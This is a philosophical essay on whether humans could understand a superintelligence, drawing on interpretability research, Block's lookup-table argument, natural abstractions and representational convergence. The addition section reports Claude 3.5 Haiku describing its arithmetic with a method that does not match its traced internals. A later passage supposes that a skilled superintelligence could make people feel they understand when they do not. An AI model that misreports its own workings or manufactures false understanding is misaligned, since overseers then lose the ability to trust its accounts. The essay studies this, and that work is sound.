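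Definitions from biology tend to be looser. Regolin and Vallortigara (2021), in *Rethinking cognition*, report that current usage matches Byrne's broad definition, which covers all handling of information. They add that this seems to imply a relatively complex nervous system. That requirement would exclude the Venus flytrap, which stores information, since it normally shuts only when something touches its hairs twice in quick succession, but has no nervous system. *Reframing cognition* (2021) introduces *basal cognition*, an approach that starts with how simple organisms come to know their surroundings, use them and avoid harm. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, compares the chemicals around it with those it met a moment before and steers accordingly.

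The table applies four of these conditions to a calculator, a plant and a language model. The verdicts are inferences from the conditions, and some are debatable.

| Condition | Calculator | Plant | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in, stores, retrieves and processes information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does so with a relatively complex nervous system | No | No | No |
| Recombines concepts and uses them when their objects are absent | No | No | Arguably |
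| Gets to know its surroundings, exploits them and avoids harm | No | Arguably | No |

The plant meets the last condition better than the language model does, but the language model does better on the condition about concepts. This disagreement comes from different interests, so more evidence about plants or language models would not remove it. Biologists want to know how thinking evolved, while philosophers of mind often want to know what is special about human thought.

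Some accounts avoid a strict boundary. *A property cluster theory of cognition* treats cognition as a kind of process whose products tend to share a cluster of properties, drawn from the tests psychologists use on animals. Something with only some of these properties can be a borderline case. Allen (2017), in *On (not) defining cognition*, goes further and denies that anything important depends on a definition. He points out that biologists can't define "life" either, and that this need not embarrass them.

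Allen seems right, at least about understanding a superintelligence. Someone who refuses to call a language model's processing "cognition" can still ask what procedure it follows and how that compares with a person's. Whether people can understand the procedure does not depend on whether it is called cognition.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and nobody programmed this one to do arithmetic.

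The researchers described the model's activity in terms of *features*, patterns inside the network that respond to some recognisable property, such as a number ending in 9. To find out what a feature responded to, they gave the model all 10,000 addition problems that pair two numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted where the feature was active. On this plot, a feature for totals of about 92 would appear as a diagonal band, and one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 would appear as a regular grid of dots. The researchers then drew a graph of which features had strengthened or weakened which others as the model computed the answer.

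They found two parallel paths. One works with approximate sizes. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works only with last digits. A feature for a number ending in 9 feeds into one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which feeds into one for a sum ending in 5. On this path the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have.

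The two paths determine the answer only in combination, and no step corresponds to carrying a 1. The nearby numbers that end in 5 are 85, 95 and 105, and only 95 is close to 92. The result is still correct if the rough estimate is wrong by as much as four in either direction.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This explains why 95 is correct, but it doesn't match the process the researchers had traced. To check whether the model had switched to the schoolbook method for this conversation, they traced the answer again in the longer exchange and found the same set of features at work.

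They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to add because training strengthened whatever produced correct sums, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written. Its explanations need not draw on the features that do the adding, so the model could be wrong about its own method without trying to deceive.

Such a graph is a hypothesis about causes, and the researchers tested part of it by interfering with the network. They had found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, one observation began at minute 6 and, judging by earlier ones, would last about 39 minutes, and the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting from 1959, the year before the journal began,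 volume 36 falls in 1995, which the model predicted. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the prediction changed. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit of a sum.

The model also uses addition as a step in longer calculations. When it is given (4 + 5) × 3, its features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9, but they also feed into the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the form of the expression, help it arrive at 27.

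These experiments support the account of the last digit better than they support the account of the rest of the network, and a graph of one sum leaves a lot out. They are enough to show that the network can add, as any schoolchild can, but does so by a process that schools do not teach. The process is not especially mysterious once described, since many people check a bill by estimating the sum and working out its last digit separately.

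### Block's talking table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, argues that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behavior. The model's ability to add by an unfamiliar method may suggest instead that any method would do, and that a system that behaves intelligently is intelligent whatever goes on inside it. Block argues against a sophisticated version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His argument has five steps.

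1. Suppose that being intelligent, at least in conversation, is just having the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.
2. People can type only so much in an hour, so there is a finite number of possible hour-long conversations. A large enough team could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are sensible.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. It would have a sensible reply to everything.
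4. This machine has, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun.
5. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block calls this conclusion *psychologism*. He deliberately defines the view he attacks in terms of a "capacity" to reply sensibly. A paralysed person, or a clever one pretending to be stupid, has that capacity without using it, so neither is a counterexample to that view. A table made last year couldn't answer questions about this year's news, but neither could an intelligent castaway.

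He makes the idea less exotic with a story about chess, which one of his commentators assured him was true. A man plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other. The man copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He always scores exactly one point out of two, which is what the Elo formula predicts for someone as strong as his opponents. Anyone who learned his method would stop treating the score as evidence of his chess ability.

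The table in Block's argument would be enormous. If a conversation lasts 20 turns, counting both speakers, and 1,000 sensible sentences are possible at each turn, the machine would need $1000^{20} = 10^{60}$ entries. The Earth contains only about $10^{50}$ atoms. Realistic assumptions require a far larger table. Block discusses an estimate of $10^{1500}$ conversations for an hour's test. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) estimates about $10^{17{,}500}$ positions for a test in which the judge types fairly freely over some 50 exchanges.

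### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a conversation such a machine could sustain under the laws of physics. He estimated that English speech carries about $\beta = 17$ bits of information a second, so there are around $2^{\beta t}$ different conversations of $t$ seconds. A machine of radius $r$ that stores $\alpha r^3$ bits can therefore cover at most

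$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}$$

seconds. Shieber was extremely generous about storage. He allowed one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about $10^{-35}$ metres across, and a machine as large as the universe. It could keep going for about 37 seconds. Since a signal has to cross the machine before it can reply, and nothing travels faster than light, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. Better engineering would hardly help, because doubling the storage buys another 0.06 seconds. By the same reckoning, the table with $10^{60}$ entries covers about 12 seconds of talk, since a choice among 1,000 sentences carries only as much information as two words of ordinary English.

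Block had anticipated this. His target is a claim about what intelligence *is*, and such a claim has to hold in imaginary cases too. A definition of life that counted paper clips as alive would be wrong even if there were no paper clips. Block's answer works against a definition of intelligence. But McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argue that Turing never offered one, and claimed only that in the actual world a machine that does well in the test thinks. Block's machine isn't a counterexample to that claim, since it can't exist in the actual world.

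Block also suggested that a smaller machine might manage with fewer stored conversations and some tricks, like those of an early program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. McDermott doubts this. Suppose a judge types "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. A pure table needs separate branches for every possible name. A program that stores the name in one place and reuses it can merge those branches, but this is ordinary programming, and the programmers would need many more such improvements to reduce $10^{17{,}500}$ to a practical size. By then, McDermott thinks, they would be doing serious research on how conversation works, and it would no longer be obvious that their program was unintelligent.

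### Whether efficiency already rules it out

Someone who measures intelligence by results could answer that Block's machine gets no credit on some measures. Chollet's measure, for instance, includes a deduction for built-in knowledge, and everything this machine can say was built in. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) makes the related complaint that a huge lookup table feels like cheating because it has packed the computation into memory. More generally, Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that how efficiently something can be computed is a philosophical question as well as a practical one, including in the debate over machine intelligence.

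Addition in a language model shows the difference between storing answers and working them out. A complete table of sums of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, while a table for adding last digits has only 100. The model uses its version of the smaller table for sums, astronomical records and the dates of journals. Storing a few facts and combining them in new cases looks much more like knowing how to add than storing every sum does.

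Block replied that an efficiency requirement concedes his point. Requiring a system to answer sensibly without an exponentially growing search or table sets a condition on what happens inside it, so anyone who does this accepts psychologism. This is only partly fair. Chollet's measure depends on what a system contained beforehand but not on the steps it takes, so it can exclude Block's table without preferring one efficient procedure to another. That is a weak form of psychologism, which someone who cares mainly about results could accept.

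Block also replied with the example of a computer that predicts what you will type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. The work grows steadily, not exponentially, as the conversation goes on, so this machine meets the efficiency requirement. Block thinks it isn't intelligent either, since it is doing physics and not philosophy, but he admits that his case for this is incomplete. The intuition that the machine isn't intelligent is weaker than it was for the table. The calculation would contain a detailed counterpart of every process in your brain, and many people would see that as a reason to credit it with thought.

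### How much the argument disqualifies

McDermott disputes the premise, which most readers accept, that the table has no intelligence. Suppose someone wrote an intelligent program that could chat like a particular aunt. Programmers often speed up software by replacing a loop with its steps written out in sequence. If the conversation can last only an hour, such mechanical changes could in principle turn the whole program into a giant table without changing any of its replies. McDermott finds no plausible point in this process at which the intelligence would disappear.

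But the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that the two ends are alike, and McDermott's own treatment of a different case counts against him. He says that if a team of actors had composed every reply in advance, someone using the table would really be talking to the actors with a delay. Filling in the aunt's replies in advance means working out what the program would say to each remark, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without in effect running the program. The table would then record the program's thinking, as the other table recorded the actors'.

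Even if Block is right about the table, he claims only that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligent behaviour. He does not claim that only human processing can. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles. He writes that refusing to call them intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". He thinks the table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving, and regrets that he can't describe it more exactly.

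So the argument doesn't support dismissing a machine merely because it doesn't think as we do. Claude doesn't add by the schoolbook method, but unlike Block's table, it combines stored pieces in new ways. Block has more recently taken the stricter position that we can attribute a mind only to beings whose organs process information with the kind of electrochemical signals that evolved brains use. That is a condition at Marr's implementation level, and the talking table doesn't justify it, because the table's fault was in its procedure.

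### What remains of the distinction

Block calls something intelligent if it has thought or reason at all, and he says he isn't comparing how intelligent different people are. If intelligence is judged by results, a large enough table would be very intelligent. This sounds absurd because the everyday word suggests both ability and thought. Adding a condition about process to the definition would avoid the absurdity, but then nobody could call a system superintelligent without first establishing how it works. It seems better to say that the table would be intelligent but its cognition would be trivial. This has little practical downside, because no real machine could hold a conversation from a table for even half a minute.

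We can infer something about a system's process from its results, because physics limits how much it can store. A machine that can talk sensibly for an hour, or add combinations of numbers it hasn't encountered before, can't have stored every answer, so it must be combining and reusing what it has. The same would be true of a superintelligence. But many procedures combine and reuse information, and we can't tell from good results alone which one a system follows.

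Mistakes may not reveal the process either. A child who forgets to carry will add 36 and 59 and get 85. A system that uses Claude's two paths would also answer 85 if its rough estimate were a little too low, and if asked how it got that answer, it might well describe carrying.

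## Whether greater intelligence means a different kind of thinking

Becoming far more intelligent than people might still require thinking differently, or any good enough thinker might end up with roughly the concepts people already have. Which is true depends partly on what makes the system superior. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that the book describes.

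### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only faster. An exact copy of a person's mind running at 10,000 times the speed of a brain would do about 27 years of thinking in one day. A ten-second question would seem to it to last more than a day.

In Marr's terms, only the implementation has changed. A person could take every step in the copy's thinking, and so could follow any short stretch of it, but nobody could keep up with all of it. Even if reading the copy's notes took a tenth as long as the thinking did, one reader would need almost three years without sleep to read a single day's notes. Three thousand readers working eight-hour shifts could keep up, but anyone assigned to the twentieth year of the copy's thinking would probably need ideas from the tenth.

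The copy might also stop thinking like a person. Someone who studies a subject for 27 years develops concepts and shorthand that a beginner lacks. With so much time, the copy could give up the shortcuts people use because they are in a hurry.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that divide into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. Companies and the scientific community work this way on a smaller scale. If the members think like people, a person could follow what any one of them contributes, even if nobody understands the whole result.

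A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that people can't manage in practice, even if it is no faster than we are. The usual analogy is the gap between people and other animals. Bostrom thinks human achievements depend substantially on our better cognitive architecture and not only on living in large societies, citing the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands. A machine could have a similar advantage over us by having more of an ability we already have, such as holding several ideas in mind at once. It could also have a talent with no human counterpart, as different from our talents as interpreting a visual scene is from arithmetic, and only this would clearly be a different kind of thinking.

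Quality of thinking is different from speed, though the distinction isn't sharp. One reason to doubt it is that a patient person with enough paper can carry out the steps of any computer program, so no problem that a computer can solve is strictly beyond us. But carrying out the steps of a thought is not the same as having it. Someone who evaluated one chess position a minute, day and night, would need about 133 years to repeat one second of Stockfish's work. At the end they would have the program's evaluations, but they might have no idea what was going on in the game.

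### How human limits shape human thought

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that many familiar features of human thinking are ways of coping with short lives, limited computation and limited communication. A machine without these limits would face a different problem, so there is no particular reason to expect it to think as we do.

A person gets less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime and often has to learn from very little of it. To survive, for example, people had to learn to recognise a tiger without seeing thousands of examples. People therefore rely on strong *inductive biases*, the influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. Developers can usually give a machine more data instead. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths calculates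 that a person talking continuously at 150 words a minute would take more than 5,000 years to say that many words.

Each person also has only one brain, with fixed processing power, so people make hard problems manageable by dividing them into subgoals and reusing partial solutions. A system with enough computing power can instead plan all the way to the end. Go experts have described some machine play as alien because they could not identify the goals behind particular moves. Griffiths thinks this is unsurprising if the machine chooses a move for a small expected advantage many steps later rather than to reach a recognisable subgoal.

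His clearest example is the Rubik's cube. Researchers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, and none takes more than 20 moves. These solutions have little underlying structure and are stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and aim for intermediate goals, such as completing one side.

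People can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they teach, write and talk. Griffiths mentions a suggestion that language builds sentences from reusable parts because people have so little time to pass on what they know. Machines can copy what they have learned directly to one another. So a collective superintelligence made of such machines could be much less like a company or a university than its name suggests, since its members might never need to put their knowledge into words.

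This argument removes one reason to expect similarity, but it doesn't show that machines will be different. Machines have limits too, and Griffiths expects them to resemble people more when they face similar constraints, such as when scientific data are scarce or a self-driving car has to react quickly. A superintelligence would presumably take on harder problems than the Rubik's cube. It couldn't store the best response to every scientific or political problem, just as Block's machine couldn't store every conversation. It would have to divide such problems into parts, though its parts might be larger than ours. Existing language models also learn from human writing, so they start with concepts that people developed under human limits.

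### Why different minds might share concepts

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* gives a more general reason to expect similar thinking. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) explains it with examples from physics. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but anyone predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do needs only the gear's angle. If balls bounce in a closed box without losing energy, chaos soon wipes out any usable information about where each one started. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box remain, and these are the kinds of quantities physicists use to describe a gas.

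The hypothesis is that most physical systems affect distant things only through a few quantities, that these quantities are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that many minds, however they are built, will learn approximately the same ones. Wentworth regards this as a mainly empirical hypothesis that researchers did not yet have the tools to test when he wrote.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a mathematical result about when one mind can be sure that another has the information needed for its concepts. Imagine that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two distant samples of the same gas, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They explain what the samples have in common by different hidden variables. Alice's variable, $\Lambda$, is a *natural latent* if

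$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

The condition on the left, called mediation, means that anyone who knows $\Lambda$ can learn nothing more about one sample by examining the other. The condition on the right, called redundancy, means that either sample is enough to work out $\Lambda$. At equilibrium, temperature at least approximately meets both conditions. Bob's variable must also account for everything the samples have in common, including their temperature, so it has to contain the temperature, whatever he calls it and however he thinks about it.

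Wentworth and Lorell also show that Alice has this guarantee only if her variable is a natural latent. Bob could use the complete state of either sample as his variable, since either would account for everything the samples share. Alice can therefore be sure of working out her variable from his only if she could work it out from either sample alone. The exact bias of a coin fails this test, because two batches of 1,000 flips both depend on it but neither is enough to determine it exactly.

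The theorem gives only limited support to the idea that people could understand a superintelligence's concepts. It assumes that the two minds make the same predictions about the things in question, but a superintelligence would often predict better than we do. Natural latents don't always exist. And even if a translation exists mathematically, people may be unable to find or use it.

A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* cites traditional Polynesian navigators, who picture a third island while sailing between two others and track its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it could be entirely imaginary. The navigators, for their part, struggled to understand Western maps. If people with nearly identical brains can form such different concepts of the same sea, machines might differ from us much more.

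Wentworth replied to a related objection that people who have never seen snow will not have a concept of it. He claims only that natural abstractions are distinct enough for two minds that share one to know which one they mean, not that all minds use all of them. This makes the hypothesis more plausible but less reassuring. A superintelligence might have natural concepts that we have not formed yet, much as some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. This leaves open whether any of them would be alien concepts, which no human could come to understand.

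### Measuring whether networks agree

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. They expect convergence for three reasons: the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer internal arrangements will work; larger networks are more likely to find the best arrangement; and training tends to favour simple solutions.

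To test this, they compared networks' *representations*, the lists of numbers into which a network converts its inputs. Two networks may use lists of different lengths, so it makes little sense to compare the numbers directly. Researchers can instead ask whether the same items are close together in both networks. The main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, the researchers found the ten pictures closest to it in a vision network. For its caption, they found the ten closest captions in a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. With $n$ picture-caption pairs and $k$ neighbours for each, the score is

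$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

A score of 1 would mean that the two networks always had the same neighbours. Chance alone would give about 0.01.

Better language models matched vision networks more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the models shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score indicates strong agreement with some noise or major differences. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that performed well on many tasks were more similar to one another than the weaker ones were. In models trained on text, the distances between colours resembled the differences that people perceive.

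In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. On some measures, longer lists of numbers produce higher scores even for unrelated networks. Networks also process information in successive layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so deeper networks are more likely to match well by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which captions went with which pictures and counted only agreement above what shuffling could produce.

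After this correction, measures of the overall arrangement no longer showed clear convergence. On one of them, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while on the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that performance and similarity are linked only on the nearest-neighbour measure.

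The agreement between vision and language models turned out to be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more items. In a small collection, a picture of a car and its caption may have the same nearest neighbour because there is only one other car. In a large one, the vision network's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. When the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still agreed far more.

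When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of items, so that the neighbourhood grew with the collection, the agreement remained stable. Vision and language networks apparently share broad categories such as cars and birds but arrange the members of each category differently. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail did not fully explain the differences. Earlier language models with higher scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning tended to match vision networks more closely, but this trend did not hold among recent models.

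Researchers also disagree about what any remaining similarity would mean. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because Huh and colleagues describe the underlying reality as a sequence of events, and a representation could not become a sequence of events. A simpler explanation is that all these networks learned from photographs and texts that people made about things they notice. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a version of this worry, which is that researchers often try to build systems that resemble human thinking. Agreement among such networks is weak evidence about a superintelligence that learned from other sources.

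### More accurate and less human

Neural networks could also become more like one another without becoming more like us. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared image-recognition networks with people and monkeys on three datasets. In each, networks resembled primates more closely as accuracy rose, but beyond a certain point the more accurate networks resembled them less.

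One study tested how well activity inside a network predicted the responses of neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain that helps it recognise objects, when both were given the same pictures. Networks that labelled pictures more accurately also predicted the neurons' responses better, up to an accuracy of about 70 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Networks at that level accounted for about half of the variation in the responses, and more accurate networks generally accounted for less.

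The second comparison used hundreds of networks from a public library and recordings of neurons in monkeys looking at different parts of natural images. Of the networks, 111 were about as accurate as people at labelling pictures, and four were better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the monkeys' neurons only about as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

For the third, people playing an online game marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognise an object. Linsley and colleagues compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. The best match explained about half of the variation in people's marks. More accurate networks matched people's marks less well and often relied on other clues, such as background textures or watermarks.

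These results show a pattern across networks that also differed in many other ways, and they concern only vision. Labelling internet photographs may reward the use of odd clues more than most tasks do. But the findings are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the convergence hypothesis, in which more capable systems always think more like us. They fit Griffiths's argument better, because networks trained on vast numbers of pictures can learn patterns that no person would have time to learn.

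Linsley and colleagues also found that this difference is not inevitable. When they trained networks to recognise objects while relying on the same parts of a picture as people do, the networks' decisions became more human-like and their activity better predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons. How a network recognises objects therefore depends on what its training rewarded as well as on its accuracy.

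### Superintelligences descended from brains

Some superintelligences might resemble biological minds because their builders used brains as a model. In *Alien minds* (2015), the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that the most advanced extraterrestrial civilisations will be forms of superintelligent AI. In another version of the chapter, she singles out *biologically inspired superintelligences*, whose designs are based on the brains of the species that created them. She makes five predictions about how they would think, each of which depends on an assumption about what would carry over from brain to machine.

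| Prediction | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Studying the original species' brain would give clues to how the machine thinks. | The machine keeps some of that brain's organisation. |
| It may represent an object as the same thing from any viewpoint. | It moves around, or receives information from devices that do. |
| Its thoughts would combine reusable parts, as sentences do. | It needs to form endless new thoughts from a limited stock of parts. |
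| It may have one or more global workspaces, which make important information available to the rest of the system. | It has specialised parts whose information it must bring together to make decisions. |
| People could understand its abilities by breaking them down into simpler ones. | Those abilities really do consist of parts with separate jobs. |

Only the first assumption depends entirely on descent from a brain. The others concern what would be useful to a mind, so they might apply to a machine with no biological ancestor. Recognising objects from different angles, for example, is useful to anything that moves.

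Knowing that a machine descends from a brain-like design may not help predict how it thinks after many generations of redesign. I. J. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design better machines, and each new design could drop features its predecessor had kept from the brain. Taking inspiration from a brain is also different from copying one in detail. Artificial neural networks take their name and basic idea from brains, yet Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate networks had become less like brains.

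We therefore cannot tell from a machine's greater intelligence alone whether its thinking would be foreign to us. It would be more useful to know where its design came from, what it learned from and which limits it works under. Even familiar thinking might be hard to understand. Anyone can follow a single solution to the Rubik's cube from the lookup table, but nobody could learn the whole table, and no one has found a booklet that could replace it.

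## Whether a true explanation could be short enough to understand

A full account of how a superintelligence makes its decisions might be too long for anyone to learn, like the lookup table for the Rubik's cube. Whether people could still understand the system depends on what understanding requires and how much a true explanation can leave out.

### What understanding requires

In *No Understanding without Explanation*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2013) argues that someone understands why a thing happens if they grasp a correct explanation of it, and that merely knowing the explanation is not enough. Suppose a student knows Newton's laws and Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and has learned from a reliable teacher that Newton's entail Kepler's, but can't see how. Strevens thinks she doesn't yet understand Kepler's laws. Kareem Khalifa defends a similar account but thinks knowing the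 explanation is enough. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) proposes that grasping a property roughly means being able to recognise instances of it.

Because the explanation must be correct, some people who feel that they understand do not. Young-earth creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. Their story may satisfy them, but they don't understand how the canyon formed. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). A superintelligence that was good at explaining things could presumably make people feel that they understood something when they didn't.

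In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) holds that people understand phenomena when they can use a theory to predict how a system will behave, and that for this the theory must be intelligible to them but need not be true. One of his tests, quoted in a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is whether scientists can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". For example, anyone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside.

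For Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, understanding consists in storing a little and recovering a lot. One person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. Wilkenfeld knew a student who memorised an entire proof in logic for an exam, and who would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. An experienced logician remembers the main idea and the rules, and rebuilds the rest. Wilkenfeld borrows a measure of length from statistics,

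$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

which is the length of a general hypothesis $H$ plus the length of whatever else someone needs to recover the data $D$ from it. For a million alternating 0s and 1s the total is tiny, since the rule, the first digit and the length are enough.

On any of these accounts, a person can understand something without having every detail in mind. The accounts differ on whether the explanation must be true, which matters when people have to simplify.

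### Steps that nobody can follow

Computers carry out far more steps than anyone could examine. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements of the process that are relevant to justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes opacity as an inability, in practice or in principle, to survey or verify the steps from input to output. Stockfish's search is opaque in practice because nobody could work through it by hand. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from human limitations.

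People may still have good reason to trust an opaque process. *Grounds for trust* (2019) defends trust in reliable computer simulations and discusses four sources of evidence for reliability, none of which requires anyone to follow every step: verification and validation, robustness tests, the record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

Opacity doesn't rule out understanding either. Wilkenfeld points out that scientists who depend on computers usually know what kind of result to expect, how to get a precise one, and what earlier calculations found. If a scientist's computer froze, we wouldn't say she had stopped understanding her subject. But someone who knew only which button to press would understand very little, however good the program was.

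### Yampolskiy's two theses

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that accurate explanations of advanced AI will sometimes be beyond us. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, defends two claims:

- *Unexplainability*: for certain decisions of an intelligent system, it is impossible to provide an explanation that is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible.
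- *Incomprehensibility*: for certain decisions of an intelligent system, it is impossible for any human to understand completely any explanation that is 100 per cent accurate.

Both claims concern only "certain decisions", and Yampolskiy grants that people can fully understand a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The two claims are equivalent if a comprehensible explanation is one that some human could understand completely.

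He uses "explanation" in two ways. For a mortgage decision, he means an account of how the system reached it. For a chess program's queen sacrifice, he means a proof that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. So an argument that nobody could follow a system's cognition does not show that nobody could follow the reasons its output is correct.

Some of his arguments are about which ideas people can form at all. These include a supposed IQ barrier and a comparison of people with weaker classes of machine. His other arguments are about how much an accurate explanation has to contain.

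### Minds with more states than ours

One argument, which Yampolskiy takes from his earlier work on possible minds, is based on counting states. Its steps are below, with an unstated premise added as step 3.

1. A human mind has a finite number of possible states.
2. Some possible minds have far more.
3. To understand a mind fully, a person needs a separate state of her own for each of its states.
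4. If there are more pigeons than pigeonholes, two pigeons must share a hole. Likewise, a person would have to use the same state for different states of the larger mind.
5. So no human could fully understand such a mind.

Step 3 is the weak point. A mechanical counter with enough wheels has more states than any human mind, however many that is, but a child can still understand how it works. The rightmost wheel moves one place at a time, and whenever a wheel passes from 9 to 0, it moves the wheel to its left by one place. The child does not have a separate thought for every number the counter can show, and having one would not help her understand it.

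Wilkenfeld argues more generally that our way of thinking about a complicated thing can be far simpler than the thing itself. Understanding has to fit inside a human head, so anyone who understands something very complicated must have a simplified version of it in mind. The states of a superintelligence might not follow a rule as simple as the counter's, but the number of states doesn't tell us whether they do.

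### Data that nobody can shorten

Yampolskiy's argument from compression is harder to answer.

1. To be useful, an explanation has to be shorter than the complete model and its input data, while keeping all the information relevant to the decision.
2. Explaining a decision is therefore a form of lossless compression, in which a shorter description allows someone to recover the original exactly.
3. No method of lossless compression can shorten every possible string of data.
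4. So some decisions have no accurate explanation that is short enough to be useful.

Step 3 is a theorem, and its proof needs only counting. There are $2^n$ different strings of $n$ bits. To shorten one of them by 10 bits or more, we need a description of at most $n - 10$ bits. The number of such descriptions, including the empty one, is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-10} = 2^{n-9} - 1.$$

Each description can stand for only one string, or nobody could recover the original. The share of strings that can shrink this much is therefore less than

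$$\frac{2^{n-9}}{2^n} = \frac{1}{512}.$$

There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits but only 2,047 descriptions of 10 bits or fewer, so fewer than 1 in 500 of those strings can have a description that short. Better software or a better-educated reader can't change this limit. Background knowledge works like a decoder, because it lets a person recover a lot from a few words, but any fixed decoder can turn each description into only one string. Learning a subject changes which strings have short descriptions, without increasing how many can have them.

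But steps 1 and 2 don't quite match. An explanation only has to keep the information relevant to the decision, and most of a large model may have no bearing on why it refused one particular loan. Lossless compression of the whole model would also keep the information about other kinds of applicant. The argument also works only if actual decisions are among the strings that can't be shortened much, and the theorem doesn't establish this.

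### Why a trained system is different

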